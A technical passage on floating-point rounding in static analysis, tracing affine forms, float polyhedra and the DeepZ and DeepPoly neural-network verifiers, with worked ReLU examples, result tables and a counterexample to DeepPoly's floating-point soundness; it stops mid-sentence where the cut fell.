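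A product of two variables is not affine, so the analyser keeps the linear part and covers the rest with one new symbol. If x = 1 + ε1 and y = 2 + ε1 + ε2, then xy is 2 + 3ε1 + ε2 plus the remainder ε1² + ε1ε2. The remainder lies in [-1, 2], which gives the form 2.5 + 3ε1 + ε2 + 1.5ε3. Its range, [-3, 8], is wider than the [0, 8] that intervals give, so Fluctuat stores an interval with each form and intersects the two. But if the program then computes xy - 2x - y, the terms in ε1 and ε2 cancel, and the form gives [-3, 0], close to the exact range of [-2.25, 0]. In the 2006 paper's comparison, polyhedra give [-8, 8].

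### A noise symbol for each rounding error

These cancellations are valid only in real arithmetic. If x is the 32-bit float nearest to 0.1 and y is 2, then ((x + y) - y) - x evaluates to about -9.7 × 10^-8 in 32-bit arithmetic, while the affine forms allow only 0.

Fluctuat therefore tracks three quantities for each variable: the floating-point value f, the value r that the same operations would produce without rounding, and the error r - f. Goubault and Putot, in *Static Analysis of Finite Precision Computations*, use an interval for f and an affine form for each of the other two. Some noise symbols stand for uncertainty about real values, such as the range of an input. Others stand for rounding errors, with a new one for each operation that rounds. An addition then takes four steps:

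1. Add the two forms for the real values.
2. Add the two forms for the errors, so that each earlier error keeps its symbol.
3. Bound the rounding error of the new result over its whole range, and add this bound to the error form with a new symbol.
4. Subtract the error form from the real form to get a range for f, and intersect it with the range from plain interval arithmetic.

Their example has x in [0, 2], then y = 0.75x and z = x - y, all in 64-bit floats. Since y can reach 1.5, its rounding error is at most 1.1 × 10^-16. Interval analysis puts z in [-1.5, 2] and adds an error of up to 2.2 × 10^-16 for the subtraction. With affine forms, the real value of z is 0.25 + 0.25ε1, which lies in [0, 0.5], and the total error is at most 1.1 × 10^-16, all from the multiplication. Pat Sterbenz proved that if each of two positive floats is at most twice the other, their difference is itself a float,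 so the subtraction is exact. Interval analysis cannot apply this theorem because it does not track how y depends on x.

Miné's 2004 rules turn the same code into z = [0.25 - 2.5δ, 0.25 + 2.5δ]x, with δ = 2^-52 and negligible terms left out. At x = 2 this allows an error of 1.1 × 10^-15, ten times Fluctuat's bound, partly because his rules cover every rounding mode. But his bound shrinks with x, and at x = 0.01 it is below 10^-17, while Fluctuat's is still 1.1 × 10^-16. Goubault and Putot acknowledge that an affine form cannot express an error proportional to the value, so they use one symbol for the largest error over the whole range.

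The separate symbols let a user trace an error to its source. In a small conjugate-gradient solver for linear equations, Fluctuat traced an error of up to 9.2 × 10^-6 to the function that evaluates the matrix, 6.6 × 10^-6 to the scalar product and 5.5 × 10^-6 to a multiply-and-add routine.

Keeping the real value separate also reveals failures that a range for f alone would not. Jean-Michel Muller devised a sequence in which each new term is 111 - (1130 - 3000/x)/y, where y is the last term and x the one before it. Starting from 11/2 and 61/11, the sequence converges to 6 in exact arithmetic but to 100 in floating point, at any precision. After 100 steps, Fluctuat's interval version reported a floating-point value of 100, a real value of 5.999... and an error of -94. An analyser that checks only for overflow would miss this error. Fluctuat traced it partly to the line that stores 61/11, which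 a float cannot represent exactly.

These error bounds assume that the floating-point program and its real counterpart take the same branch at every test. Fluctuat warns the user when the two might take different branches, because the bounds may then be unsound. It was still practical enough for industry. *Static Analysis of the Accuracy in Control Systems* (Goubault, Putot and colleagues, 2007) reports on its use for aircraft engine control and for a filter in a nuclear reactor's protection system. The filter had an output between about 8 and 23, which rounding could change by at most 0.0002.

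Goubault and Putot (2009) formalised the domain for real values in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*. They call a tuple of affine forms an *affine set*. The symbols in an affine set refer to the program's inputs, so the set describes both the possible values and how they depend on the inputs. APRON, a public library of abstract domains, included a preliminary version of the domain named Taylor1+, which handles only computations in real numbers. Neural network researchers started from that library.

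### Noise symbols or interval coefficients?

An analyser can also store rounding errors by widening the coefficients of a form into intervals. This takes less work, but the errors can no longer cancel. The 2006 paper illustrates the problem with a loop that repeats x = x - a·x, where a is between 0 and 1 and x starts in [0, 2]. Each pass multiplies the true value of x by 1 - a, so it shrinks.

Suppose the analyser bounds the rounding error in x only by the interval [-d, d]. Both occurrences of x carry the same error, but the interval does not record this, so the analyser must use the worst case for each. Every pass then multiplies d by 1 + a and adds new rounding error. If a noise symbol represents the error instead, the symbol appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so each pass multiplies the old error by 1 - a. For a = 0.1 and 32-bit floats, the paper's formulas give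 an error bound after 150 passes of about 0.96 with the interval and 2.7 × 10^-12 with the symbol.

Interval coefficients behave like [-d, d] in this example. If two forms both contain the term [0.9, 1.1]ε1, their difference contains [-0.2, 0.2]ε1, even if both coefficients came from the same rounded number. The midpoints cancel, but the uncertainty doubles.

Noise symbols require more computation because each operation that rounds adds a symbol, which may appear in every later form. Addition takes time proportional to the number of symbols, and multiplying two forms takes time proportional to the square of that number. A loop may need a new symbol for each operation on each pass. In 2006, Goubault and Putot avoided this by keeping symbols for the real values and storing the errors in three intervals: one for the error at the lower end of the real range, one for the error at the upper end,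 and one for the largest error anywhere. In the loop above, the lower end is 0, where no rounding occurs, so the analyser can still prove that x never becomes negative. Fluctuat can also merge older symbols and keep only those from the last few passes.

In a neural network, the main obstacle is the number of operations. The larger fully connected MNIST network in the DeepZ paper has six layers of 500 neurons and about 1.6 million weights. Each weight requires a multiplication and an addition, so one run involves some 3.3 million operations that may round, too many to give each its own symbol. One symbol per neuron, covering the rounding of its whole sum, would add only about 3,000. Interval coefficients add no symbols, but each stores two numbers instead of one and takes roughly twice the arithmetic, however many operations came before.

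Either method can also cover the analyser's own rounding. The 2006 version of Fluctuat used interval coefficients with outward rounding for this, so the idea is older than DeepZ. In their later paper, Goubault and Putot instead bound the rounding error in each coefficient and put it into new noise terms. A user can then see how much of the final bound comes from the analyser's limited precision.

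### AI2: zonotopes for networks

Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, credit the analyser AI2 with the first use of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks. AI2 can use any domain in APRON, including intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra. Zonotopes suit neural networks well because most of a network's computation is affine, and zonotopes represent affine steps exactly in real arithmetic.

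ReLU is harder. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) treats it as a choice between two cases. The analyser cuts the zonotope into a part where the neuron's input x is at least 0 and a part where x is negative, sets x to 0 in the negative part, and encloses both results in a single zonotope. Both the cut and the join can lose precision. A piece of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, so AI2 approximates the cut by narrowing the ranges of some noise symbols. The join is also difficult because there is not always a unique smallest zonotope enclosing two sets, as Goubault and Putot had noted in 2009.

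Gehr and colleagues could still prove far more with zonotopes than with intervals. They tested whether a network keeps its label when an image's bright pixels get brighter, using ten images and six brightness limits. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, they proved 11 of the 60 properties with intervals and 43 with zonotopes. Polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks. The largest network in the tests had 53,000 neurons. However, AI2's soundness theorem is about functions on real vectors, so it does not cover floating-point rounding in a network's computations.

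### DeepZ's interval affine form

Singh and colleagues, a group that included Gehr and Mirman, kept the zonotopes but replaced AI2's treatment of ReLU and added protection against rounding. DeepZ stores each variable as an *interval affine form*,

x = [a0, b0] + [a1, b1]·ε1 + ... + [an, bn]·εn.

DeepZ's representation is Miné's interval linear form with noise symbols in place of program variables. The noise symbols represent uncertain inputs and the precision lost at activation functions, while the interval coefficients account for rounding errors.

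To stay sound under floating-point rounding, DeepZ uses directed rounding and adds "suitable error values", for which its paper refers to Miné's 2004 article. Presumably the directed rounding covers the analyser's arithmetic and the error values cover the network's. The paper doesn't derive the error values, give a formula for them, or state which number format or order of additions they assume.

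Miné's proof should carry over to an affine layer, because its induction works whether the forms contain variables or noise symbols. The proof would still cover only the order of additions that the analyser assumed. Urban and Miné likewise say in their review that DeepZ achieves floating-point soundness by the 2004 method, but they don't give the details.

### The ReLU rule

Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds of a neuron's input x (here u is not the unit roundoff). If l is positive, ReLU changes nothing, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Both cases are exact. If 0 lies between the bounds, DeepZ encloses the graph of ReLU from x = l to x = u in a parallelogram whose top and bottom edges have slope λ. DeepZ chooses λ to minimise the parallelogram's area.

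The lower line is y = λx. For a small λ, the upper line must pass through the point (u, u), so the vertical gap between the lines is (1 - λ)u. For a large λ, it must pass through (l, 0), and the gap is -λl. The area is the gap times u - l. It falls as λ increases in the first case and rises in the second, so the minimum is where the two gaps are equal:

λ = u/(u - l).

Half the gap at this slope is μ = -ul/(2(u - l)), and the output is

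y = λx + μ + μ·εnew,

where εnew is a new noise symbol. The other variables keep their forms, so DeepZ can process each neuron separately, in time proportional to the number of symbols. It doesn't have to cut or join anything.

In the small network from the DeepPoly paper, the first two neurons both have inputs in [-2, 2], so λ and μ are both 0.5. Their outputs are 0.5 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε3 and 0.5 + 0.5ε1 - 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε4, which sum to 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4 and give a range of [-1, 3]. Minimising the area does not guarantee the tightest range. The upper bound of 3 is closer to the true maximum of 2 than the 4 from intervals, but the lower bound of -1 is looser than the 0 from intervals because the lower line y = λx drops below 0 for negative x.

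### One ReLU in 32-bit floats

DeepZ replaces λ and μ by intervals between two floats, one rounded down and one rounded up. Suppose l = -1 and u = 2, and let the input be x = 0.5 + 1.5ε1, which has exactly this range. Then λ = 2/3 and μ = 1/3, and neither is a float. Every intermediate result is exact apart from the final division, so each interval runs from one float to the next. In 32-bit arithmetic, multiplying out the rule gives these coefficients:

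| Quantity | Exact value | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| slope λ | 2/3 | [0.66666663, 0.66666669] | 2^-24, about 6.0 × 10^-8 |
| offset μ | 1/3 | [0.33333331, 0.33333334] | 2^-25, about 3.0 × 10^-8 |
| constant of y | 2/3 | [0.66666663, 0.66666669] | 2^-24, about 6.0 × 10^-8 |
| coefficient of ε1 in y | 1 | [1 - 2^-24, 1 + 2^-23] | 3 × 2^-24, about 1.8 × 10^-7 |
| coefficient of εnew in y | 1/3 | [0.33333331, 0.33333334] | 2^-25, about 3.0 × 10^-8 |

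The coefficient of ε1 is 1.5λ. Its lower end is a float, but its upper end, 1 + 2^-25, is not, so it must be rounded up to 1 + 2^-23.

With exact coefficients, the output would range over [-2/3, 2]. The intervals extend this by less than 2 × 10^-7 at each end. The true range of ReLU is [0, 2], so the straight lines extend the range by 2/3 at the lower end, millions of times more than the rounding does.

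All the widths in the table come from the analyser's arithmetic. The network never computes λ or μ, and its ReLU does not round, because it returns either its input or 0. The network's rounding comes from the sum before the ReLU. If DeepZ applies Miné's rules to that sum, 784 terms can turn a coefficient of 1 into an interval about a thousand times wider than the widest one in the table.

### Sigmoid and tanh

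DeepZ also handles the sigmoid function, e^x/(1 + e^x), and the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh. Both curves are S-shaped: they always rise, steeply in the middle and less and less towards the ends. For such a function f, DeepZ again uses two parallel lines, but requires the output to have exactly the range [f(l), f(u)]. Among the slopes that allow this, the one with the smallest area is the smaller of the two slopes of the curve at l and u:

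- λ = min(f'(l), f'(u));
- μ1 = (f(u) + f(l) - λ(u + l))/2;
- μ2 = (f(u) - f(l) - λ(u - l))/2.

The output is y = λx + μ1 + μ2·εnew. For the sigmoid with l = -1 and u = 2, λ is about 0.105, μ1 about 0.522 and μ2 about 0.148. With the same input form as before, the output ranges from 0.269 to 0.881. These are the sigmoid's values at -1 and 2, so this rule, unlike the ReLU rule, does not widen the range.

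DeepZ again encloses each of these numbers between floats. When it computes μ1 and μ2, it also adds an error to account for floating-point addition not being associative. The paper doesn't give the size of this error or explain why DeepZ needs it. Outward-rounded interval arithmetic already contains the exact μ1 and μ2 whatever order it adds the terms in, so the extra error looks like a precaution.

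The network's own sigmoid is a bigger problem, because it needs an exponential, whose accuracy depends on the software library. The IEEE standard fixes how the four basic operations and the square root round, and Miné's rules cover the four operations. DeepZ's rule encloses the exact value of the sigmoid, but the theorem includes no term for the library's error. Floating-point soundness for sigmoid and tanh networks therefore depends on an assumption about the library that ReLU networks do not need. Goubault and colleagues had met the same problem with a logarithm in the reactor filter, and made its error a parameter of the analysis.

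### Results in 2018

Singh and colleagues used DeepZ to try to prove local robustness, up to a given perturbation per pixel, for the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR10 (a set of small colour photographs). The table gives the results for their large networks, all with ReLU. "Skip" is a network in which two branches run side by side and then merge.

| Images | Network | Hidden units | Perturbation | Verified | Average time (s) |
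|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 |
| MNIST | Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 |
| CIFAR10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 |

DeepZ verified 97% of the properties for ConvSuper at a perturbation of 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. These runs used a parallel version of DeepZ on a 14-core processor with 512 GB of memory. On ConvBig, the time more than tripled as the perturbation grew from 0.1 to 0.3, because more neurons could take either sign and each such neuron adds a noise symbol.

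The high percentages depend on how the networks were trained. All the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation to make a network easier to prove robust. On a smaller convolutional network for CIFAR10, DeepZ verified more properties when the network was trained this way than when it was trained without any defence. Results for other activation functions were mixed. At a perturbation of 0.1, DeepZ verified 82% of the properties of a medium-sized MNIST network with sigmoid units, but only 33% for the same architecture with tanh.

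On a fully connected network with 610 units, DeepZ was much faster and more precise than AI2, and as precise as Fast-Lin, a certifier that does not account for rounding. This suggests the rounding protection reduced precision only slightly on a small network, but DeepZ and Fast-Lin differ in other ways. The paper does not report a run of DeepZ without the protection, which would have measured the effect directly.

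## 2008 to 2019: polyhedra, and how DeepPoly handles rounding

DeepZ encloses ReLU in a parallelogram because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. A triangle would often fit more tightly, but it requires a polyhedra domain, and in 2004 Miné knew of none that computed soundly in floating-point arithmetic.

Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced the polyhedra domain in 1978. It describes the possible values of a program's variables by linear inequalities such as 3x + y ≤ 10, with any coefficients and any number of variables. Miné's conversion of interval linear forms produced expressions the domain could use, but the domain still calculated in exact fractions, which need a lot of computation, especially when the analyzed program uses floats. In the rate limiter, for example, the statement R = X - S produces coefficients of 1 ± 2^-23 and constants of ±2^-149.

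Directed rounding is enough to implement intervals and octagons soundly in floats, but Miné points out in his lecture notes that it is not enough for polyhedra. For octagons, the analyser only has to round constants, but polyhedral inequalities also have coefficients to round. The effect of rounding a coefficient depends on the sign of its variable, so no single direction is always safe. For example, rounding 1/3 up in x/3 ≤ 1 weakens the inequality for negative x but strengthens it for positive x.

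### Polyhedra with float coefficients

*A Sound Floating-Point Polyhedra Abstract Domain* (Chen, Miné and Cousot, 2008) presents FPPol, a prototype that solves this problem. FPPol stores every coefficient as a 64-bit float, but each inequality keeps its exact mathematical meaning, so the usual algebra still applies. Miné's linearisation separately handles rounding in the program under analysis. Most polyhedra libraries store a polyhedron's corners as well as its inequalities, but FPPol stores only the inequalities, and all its operations reduce to two algorithms, elimination and linear programming.

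Elimination removes a variable x from a set of inequalities while keeping what they imply about the other variables. The analyser needs it whenever the program overwrites x, and also where two branches meet. The classic method, Fourier-Motzkin elimination, takes an inequality with a positive coefficient of x and one with a negative coefficient, scales them so that the two coefficients cancel, and adds them. FPPol does this in three steps:

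1. Divide each inequality by the absolute value of its coefficient of x, using interval arithmetic with outward rounding. A float divided by itself is exactly 1, so x now has the coefficient 1 or -1. The other coefficients become narrow intervals.
2. Add the two inequalities. The terms in x cancel exactly.
3. Replace each remaining interval coefficient [a, b] by a single float d inside it, as Miné's conversion did with the midpoint, and add max(b - d, d - a) times the variable's largest absolute value to the right-hand side, rounding up.

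The third step depends on knowing a range for every variable. The paper's example is [0, 2]x + y ≤ 2, with x and y both between -10 and 5. Choosing d = 1 gives x + y ≤ 12, which excludes nothing, because x + y cannot exceed 10 within those ranges. The intervals that come from rounding are millions of times narrower, so the loss is normally tiny. But if a variable has no finite range, even a tiny interval makes the right-hand side infinite, and the inequality is lost.

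That can happen in very simple cases. One example is eliminating x from 3x + y ≤ 10 and -7x + y ≤ 10, where x and y are at most 10 but unbounded below. Dividing the inequalities by 3 and 7 respectively leaves an inexact coefficient for y and therefore no bound at all. FPPol can instead multiply the first inequality by 7 and the second by 3, which is sound as long as the product 3 × 7 is exact, and obtain 10y ≤ 100.

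Linear programming finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. The analyser uses it to check whether one inequality follows from others. Fast solvers compute in floats, and the optimum they report may be too high or too low. FPPol corrects it with a method that Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published in 2004. Suppose the analyser needs a lower bound on c·x for all x with Ax ≤ b. The solver supplies a vector y with one non-positive entry per inequality, chosen so that the transpose of A times y is approximately c. Let r be the difference between that product and c. Then

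c·x = y·(Ax) - r·x ≥ y·b - r·x.

The inequality holds for *every* non-positive y. FPPol encloses r by interval arithmetic and uses the worst value of y·b - r·x over the known ranges of the variables as its bound. The bound is therefore sound even if the solver returns an inaccurate y, though a poor y makes it loose.

The check can therefore return only "true" or "don't know". Elimination produces many redundant inequalities, and the corrected solver fails to recognise some of them, so Chen and colleagues suggest using the uncorrected solver to decide which to delete. It may delete an inequality that was needed, but that only makes the polyhedron larger. The precision lost when branches meet is more serious, and FPPol recovers part of it by adding back every inequality from either branch that it can prove for both.

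They compared FPPol with NewPolka, a library that uses exact fractions. On six small integer programs, the two libraries produced identical results, and NewPolka was three to five times faster. On a version of Miné's rate limiter in 32-bit floats, FPPol was faster in every run. The table shows the results for different initial ranges of the output Y. The analyser follows the loop for a set number of passes before it starts widening.

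| Initial range of Y | Passes before widening | FPPol (ms) | NewPolka (ms) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±128 | 3 | 125 | 394 | equal up to rounding |
| ±128 | 4 | 227 | 809 | FPPol stronger |
| ±128.000047683 | 6 | 510 | 1,889 | equal up to rounding |
| ±128.000047683 | 7 | 238 | 2,435 | FPPol stronger |
| ±128.000047684 | 1 | 57 | 116 | equal up to rounding |

The smallest range that polyhedra can prove stable is about ±128.000047684, compared with the ±144.00005 that Chen and colleagues give for octagons. FPPol found this range from all three starting points, but NewPolka found it only when it started from that range. Starting from ±128.000047683, NewPolka failed even after 100 passes without widening, which took 413 seconds. Rounding improved the result in this example because FPPol's small over-estimates push the range past the point where it becomes stable, much as Miné's octagon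 analysis deliberately enlarged unstable bounds.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the soundness guarantee adds little running time, because the linear programming solver took more than 85% of the time on float programs and an unsound version would also need the solver. This is plausible, but they did not time an unsound version. They also tested small programs and left larger ones to future work.

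*Interval Polyhedra* (Chen, Miné and colleagues, 2009), a follow-up, skips the third step and keeps the interval coefficients in the inequalities. Such inequalities can describe sets that are non-convex or even disconnected. For example, [-1, 1]x ≤ -1 holds if some coefficient between -1 and 1 satisfies it, which means x is at most -1 or at least 1. DeepPoly also keeps interval coefficients but restricts the inequalities so severely that it needs neither general elimination nor a solver.

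### Two linear bounds per neuron

DeepPoly treats the weighted sum of each neuron and the output of its activation function as separate variables, numbered in the order in which the network computes them. For every variable it stores four things:

- one lower bound, which is a linear expression in earlier variables;
- one upper bound of the same kind;
- a number l that the variable never goes below;
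- a number u that it never exceeds.

A network with n variables therefore has only 2n linear constraints, whereas general polyhedra can need exponentially many. The box defined by l and u must also contain every point that the linear bounds allow, a condition Singh and colleagues call the domain invariant. Later steps use l and u directly, so they would be unsound if the box were too small.

For a weighted sum, both linear bounds are the sum itself, so nothing is lost. For ReLU with an input x between l < 0 and u > 0, the tightest convex enclosure is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its upper edge is

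y ≤ u(x - l)/(u - l),

and its two lower edges are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. DeepPoly can keep only one of the lower edges. If it kept both, a sum of p such outputs with positive weights would have 2^p possible lower bounds, one for each combination.

Keeping y ≥ 0 gives a triangle of area u(u - l)/2, and keeping y ≥ x gives one of area -l(u - l)/2. DeepPoly chooses the smaller, so it keeps y ≥ 0 when u ≤ -l and y ≥ x otherwise. When it keeps y ≥ x, it must also set the numerical lower bound of y to l, because the linear bounds allow negative values even though ReLU never returns one. DeepPoly's triangle is never larger than DeepZ's parallelogram, which has area -lu, and the two areas are equal when u = -l.

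DeepPoly calculates l and u for a new variable by *back-substitution*. It starts from the variable's linear bound and replaces each earlier variable with that variable's own linear bound, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. For a lower bound, it replaces each variable that has a positive coefficient with its lower bound, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its upper bound. For an upper bound, it does the reverse.

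The small network used in earlier sections is the paper's own example, and it has two more neurons and two outputs. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie in [-1, 1]. It computes

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2);
- h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and h4 = ReLU(h1 - h2);
- the scores s1 = h3 + h4 + 1 and s2 = h4.

The task is to prove that s1 is always greater than s2. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 both lie in [-2, 2], so the ReLU rule gives

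0 ≤ h1 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 0.5(x1 - x2) + 1.

Adding these gives 0 ≤ h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, so the sum lies in [0, 3]. Intervals gave [0, 4] and DeepZ's rule gave [-1, 3]. Because the sum is never negative, h3 equals h1 + h2 exactly. Similarly, h1 - h2 lies in [-2, 2], which puts h4 in [0, 2].

Bounding the scores separately is not enough for a proof. It puts s1 in [1, 5.5] and s2 in [0, 2], so s1 - s2 could be as low as -1. DeepPoly instead adds a new variable for the difference and substitutes backwards:

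1. s1 - s2 = (h3 + h4 + 1) - h4 = h3 + 1.
2. Replacing h3 gives h1 + h2 + 1.
3. The lower bounds of h1 and h2 are 0, so the difference is at least 1.
4. Their upper bounds give 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 - x2) + 3 = x1 + 3, so the difference is at most 4.

The difference therefore lies in [1, 4], and the proof succeeds because h4 cancels in the first step. (The exact range is [1, 3].)

For a single variable, back-substitution takes time proportional to n²L, where n is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers. Stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and inserting the numbers l and u there can save time but loses some precision. Variables within a layer do not depend on each other, so DeepPoly can process them in parallel.

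ETH Zurich's *ERAN*, the software package that contains DeepZ, DeepPoly and their successors, comes with a comparison of the two on large networks trained with DiffAI:

| Images | Network | Perturbation | DeepZ verified | DeepPoly verified | DeepZ time (s) | DeepPoly time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 | 50 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 | 61 |
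| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 | 88 |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 | 400 |
| CIFAR10 | ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 | 322 |
| CIFAR10 | ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 | 331 |

DeepPoly was three to ten times slower on these networks, and it was more precise mainly at larger perturbations. At a perturbation of 0.2 on MNIST, DeepZ was slightly more precise, so a smaller area at each ReLU does not guarantee a tighter final bound. On a fully connected MNIST network with 610 units, Singh and colleagues found DeepPoly both faster and more precise than DeepZ, Fast-Lin and AI2. Since DeepZ and DeepPoly both include protection against rounding, none of these figures measures how much that protection affects speed or precision.

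### The floating-point version

The rules so far assume exact arithmetic. In Section 4.7 of their paper, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the rules become unsound in floating-point arithmetic unless the analyser accounts for rounding, and they give a modified version of the domain that does.

The first change makes every coefficient and constant in a linear bound an interval with floating-point endpoints, as in Miné's interval linear forms. All calculations with these intervals use directed rounding.

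The second change is to the concretisation. An abstract element stands for a set of real vectors in the exact version, but in the floating-point version it stands for all vectors of floats in which each variable lies between the lowest value of its lower bound and the highest value of its upper bound. These bounds are evaluated with directed rounding. In 2008, Chen and colleagues had instead given inequalities with float coefficients an exact meaning over the rational numbers.

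A set of floats suits a claim about a deployed network, but the value of a bound then depends on the order of its additions, which the definition does not fix. The same written bound can therefore represent two different sets, just as the sum 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 gave [0, 2] in one order and [1, 1] in another.

For ReLU, only the upper edge of the triangle needs new arithmetic. The lower edge has a slope of exactly 0 or 1, so it involves no rounding. The upper edge becomes y ≤ [ψ-, ψ+]x + [μ-, μ+], where the intervals come from the quotients

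ψ = u/(u - l) and μ = -lu/(u - l),

with each operation rounded outwards. The choice between the two lower edges only compares u with -l, and a wrong choice would cost precision but not soundness. Max pooling, in which a neuron passes on the largest of several inputs, is also easy because its output is one of its inputs and needs no rounding.

The sigmoid needs more care. To the left of 0, where the curve bends upwards, DeepPoly's upper bound is the straight line joining the curve's points at l and u. If the analyser starts the line at l and rounding makes its slope slightly too small, the line drops below the curve before reaching u, and the bound is false from there on. Singh and colleagues note that this happens frequently when perturbations are small.

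For example, suppose the input ranges over an interval of width 10^-6 just above -1. The sigmoid rises by only about 2 × 10^-7, and neighbouring 32-bit floats near its value of 0.269 are 3 × 10^-8 apart. If each end value is known only to lie between two neighbouring floats, the interval for the rise has a width of 6 × 10^-8, about 30% of the rise, and the slope is equally uncertain.

When DeepPoly detects that a line cuts the curve, it replaces both linear bounds with a box, which bounds the output between the rounded values of the sigmoid at l and u but does not capture how the output depends on the input. The box is sound as long as those values are, which depends on the software library's exponential function, as in DeepZ. For a narrow range the box is small, but a linear enclosure would be smaller still, because the curve's deviation from a straight line is proportional to the square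 of the range's width, while the height of the box shrinks only in proportion to the width.

### Three cases in back-substitution

Interval coefficients also complicate back-substitution, because the sign of a coefficient decides which bound to insert. Suppose the analyser wants a lower bound and the current expression contains the term [w-, w+]v, where v lies between l and u. There are three cases:

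- If w- is at least 0, replace v by its lower linear bound.
- If w+ is at most 0, replace v by its upper linear bound.
- If the interval has 0 strictly inside it, replace the whole term by the lowest value of [w-, w+] × [l, u], which is a constant.

In the last case, the true coefficient could have either sign, so neither linear bound is safe and DeepPoly drops the link between v and the inputs. This typically happens when the exact coefficient would be 0. For example, suppose v reaches a neuron by two paths whose effects should cancel, both with a coefficient of 2/3. Subtracting the 32-bit intervals leaves [-2^-24, 2^-24]. With v in [-2, 2], the term lowers the bound by 2^-23, or about 1.2 × 10^-7, while exact arithmetic would not lower it at all.

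The loss is at most the width of the interval times the largest absolute value of v, so it is small when the interval is narrow. But cancellation can leave a wide interval. Neighbouring 32-bit floats near 10^6 are 1/16 apart, so if two inexact coefficients of that size cancel, the result is an interval about 0.1 wide. This can happen more often in deep networks, because each coefficient is a sum over many paths through the network. FPPol used the same technique when very small and very large coefficients in one system made its solver unstable. It set d = 0 for the offending term and moved the whole term into the constant.

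### A slope of 2/3

The paper's example uses only slopes of 0.5 and 1, which are floats. Rounding matters for a neuron with the input x = x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.5, where x1 and x2 again lie in [-1, 1], so x lies in [-1, 2]. Let y = ReLU(x), and let the next layer compute z = 3y. The slope ψ and the intercept μ are both 2/3, so in exact arithmetic y ≤ (2/3)x + 2/3.

Back-substitution for the upper bound of z first multiplies this line by 3, which gives 2x + 2, and then replaces x to give 2x1 + x2 + 3. With both inputs at 1, the bound is 6. The same steps in 32-bit floats, with outward rounding, give:

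| Quantity | Exact value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| ψ and μ | 2/3 | [0.66666663, 0.66666669] |
| coefficient of x, after multiplying by 3 | 2 | [2 - 2^-23, 2 + 2^-22] |
| coefficient of x1 | 2 | [2 - 2^-23, 2 + 2^-22] |
| coefficient of x2 | 1 | [1 - 2^-24, 1 + 2^-23] |
| constant, after replacing x | 3 | [3 - 2^-22, 3 + 2^-21] |

The upper ends are farther from the exact values than the lower ends, partly because the gap between floats doubles at 1 and at 2. If the analyser starts with the constant, adds the x1 term and then the x2 term, and rounds up each time, it gets z ≤ 6 + 3 × 2^-21, or about 6.0000014. If it adds the two input terms first, it gets z ≤ 6 + 2^-20, or about 6.000001. Both bounds are valid for the exact value of z, because rounding up at each addition gives an upper bound on the exact sum in any order.

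Here, using the stored number u = 2 for y would have given 6 without any rounding. Back-substitution tightens the bound only when contributions from several neurons cancel, as h4 did in the paper's example.

### What the proof covers

Singh and colleagues prove in Section 4.6 that each transformer is sound and preserves the domain invariant, but all these theorems are about real arithmetic. They state no theorem for the floating-point version in Section 4.7, so its soundness has to follow from the rules.

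The rules are sufficient to make the floating-point version theoretically sound for the function on the reals. Each interval coefficient contains the exact coefficient, and directed rounding preserves this through every addition and multiplication. The proof for back-substitution in Section 4.6 shows by induction that a valid lower bound stays valid after each replacement. The same induction works with interval coefficients if "valid" means that the true value is at least the lowest value of the expression. The third sign case is ordinary interval multiplication.

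A single layer's linear bounds contain the values that the network computes in floating point if the analyser evaluates the bounds as written and adds each neuron's terms in the same order as the network. Because rounding is monotonic, the network's sum then lies between the sums that the analyser computes by rounding down and by rounding up.

Back-substitution multiplies out brackets in the symbolic bounds, collects terms from different neurons and cancels them. These steps are valid for real numbers but not for floats. The coefficient of x1 in a bound several layers later is a sum over paths through the network, and the network never computes that sum. Directed rounding encloses the exact value of the coefficient but does not account for rounding in the neurons along those paths.

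The paper's own example is enough to show the gap. Let x1 = 0 and x2 = 2^-25, about 3 × 10^-8, and run the network in 32-bit floats rounded to nearest:

1. h1 is 2^-25 and h2 is 0.
2. h3 and h4 are both 2^-25.
3. s1 is 2^-25 + 2^-25 + 1. The exact sum, 1 + 2^-24, lies midway between 1 and the next float, so the network returns 1.
4. s2 is 2^-25.

The exact difference between the two returned scores is 1 - 2^-25, slightly less than DeepPoly's lower bound of 1. The rules in Section 4.7 do not change that bound. All the coefficients in the example are floats and every step of the back-substitution is exact, so directed rounding does not widen the result.

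If the network itself subtracts s2 from s1, rounding to nearest happens to restore the result to 1, but rounding towards minus infinity gives 1 - 2^-24. This value satisfies all the linear bounds under the paper's floating-point concretisation but lies outside the box [1, 4]. So the floating-point version, as printed, does not preserve the domain invariant, although Singh and colleagues proved that the exact version does.

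Miné's error terms would close the gap for a known order of additions. With δ = 2^-23 and negligible terms left out, his rules turn the first score into

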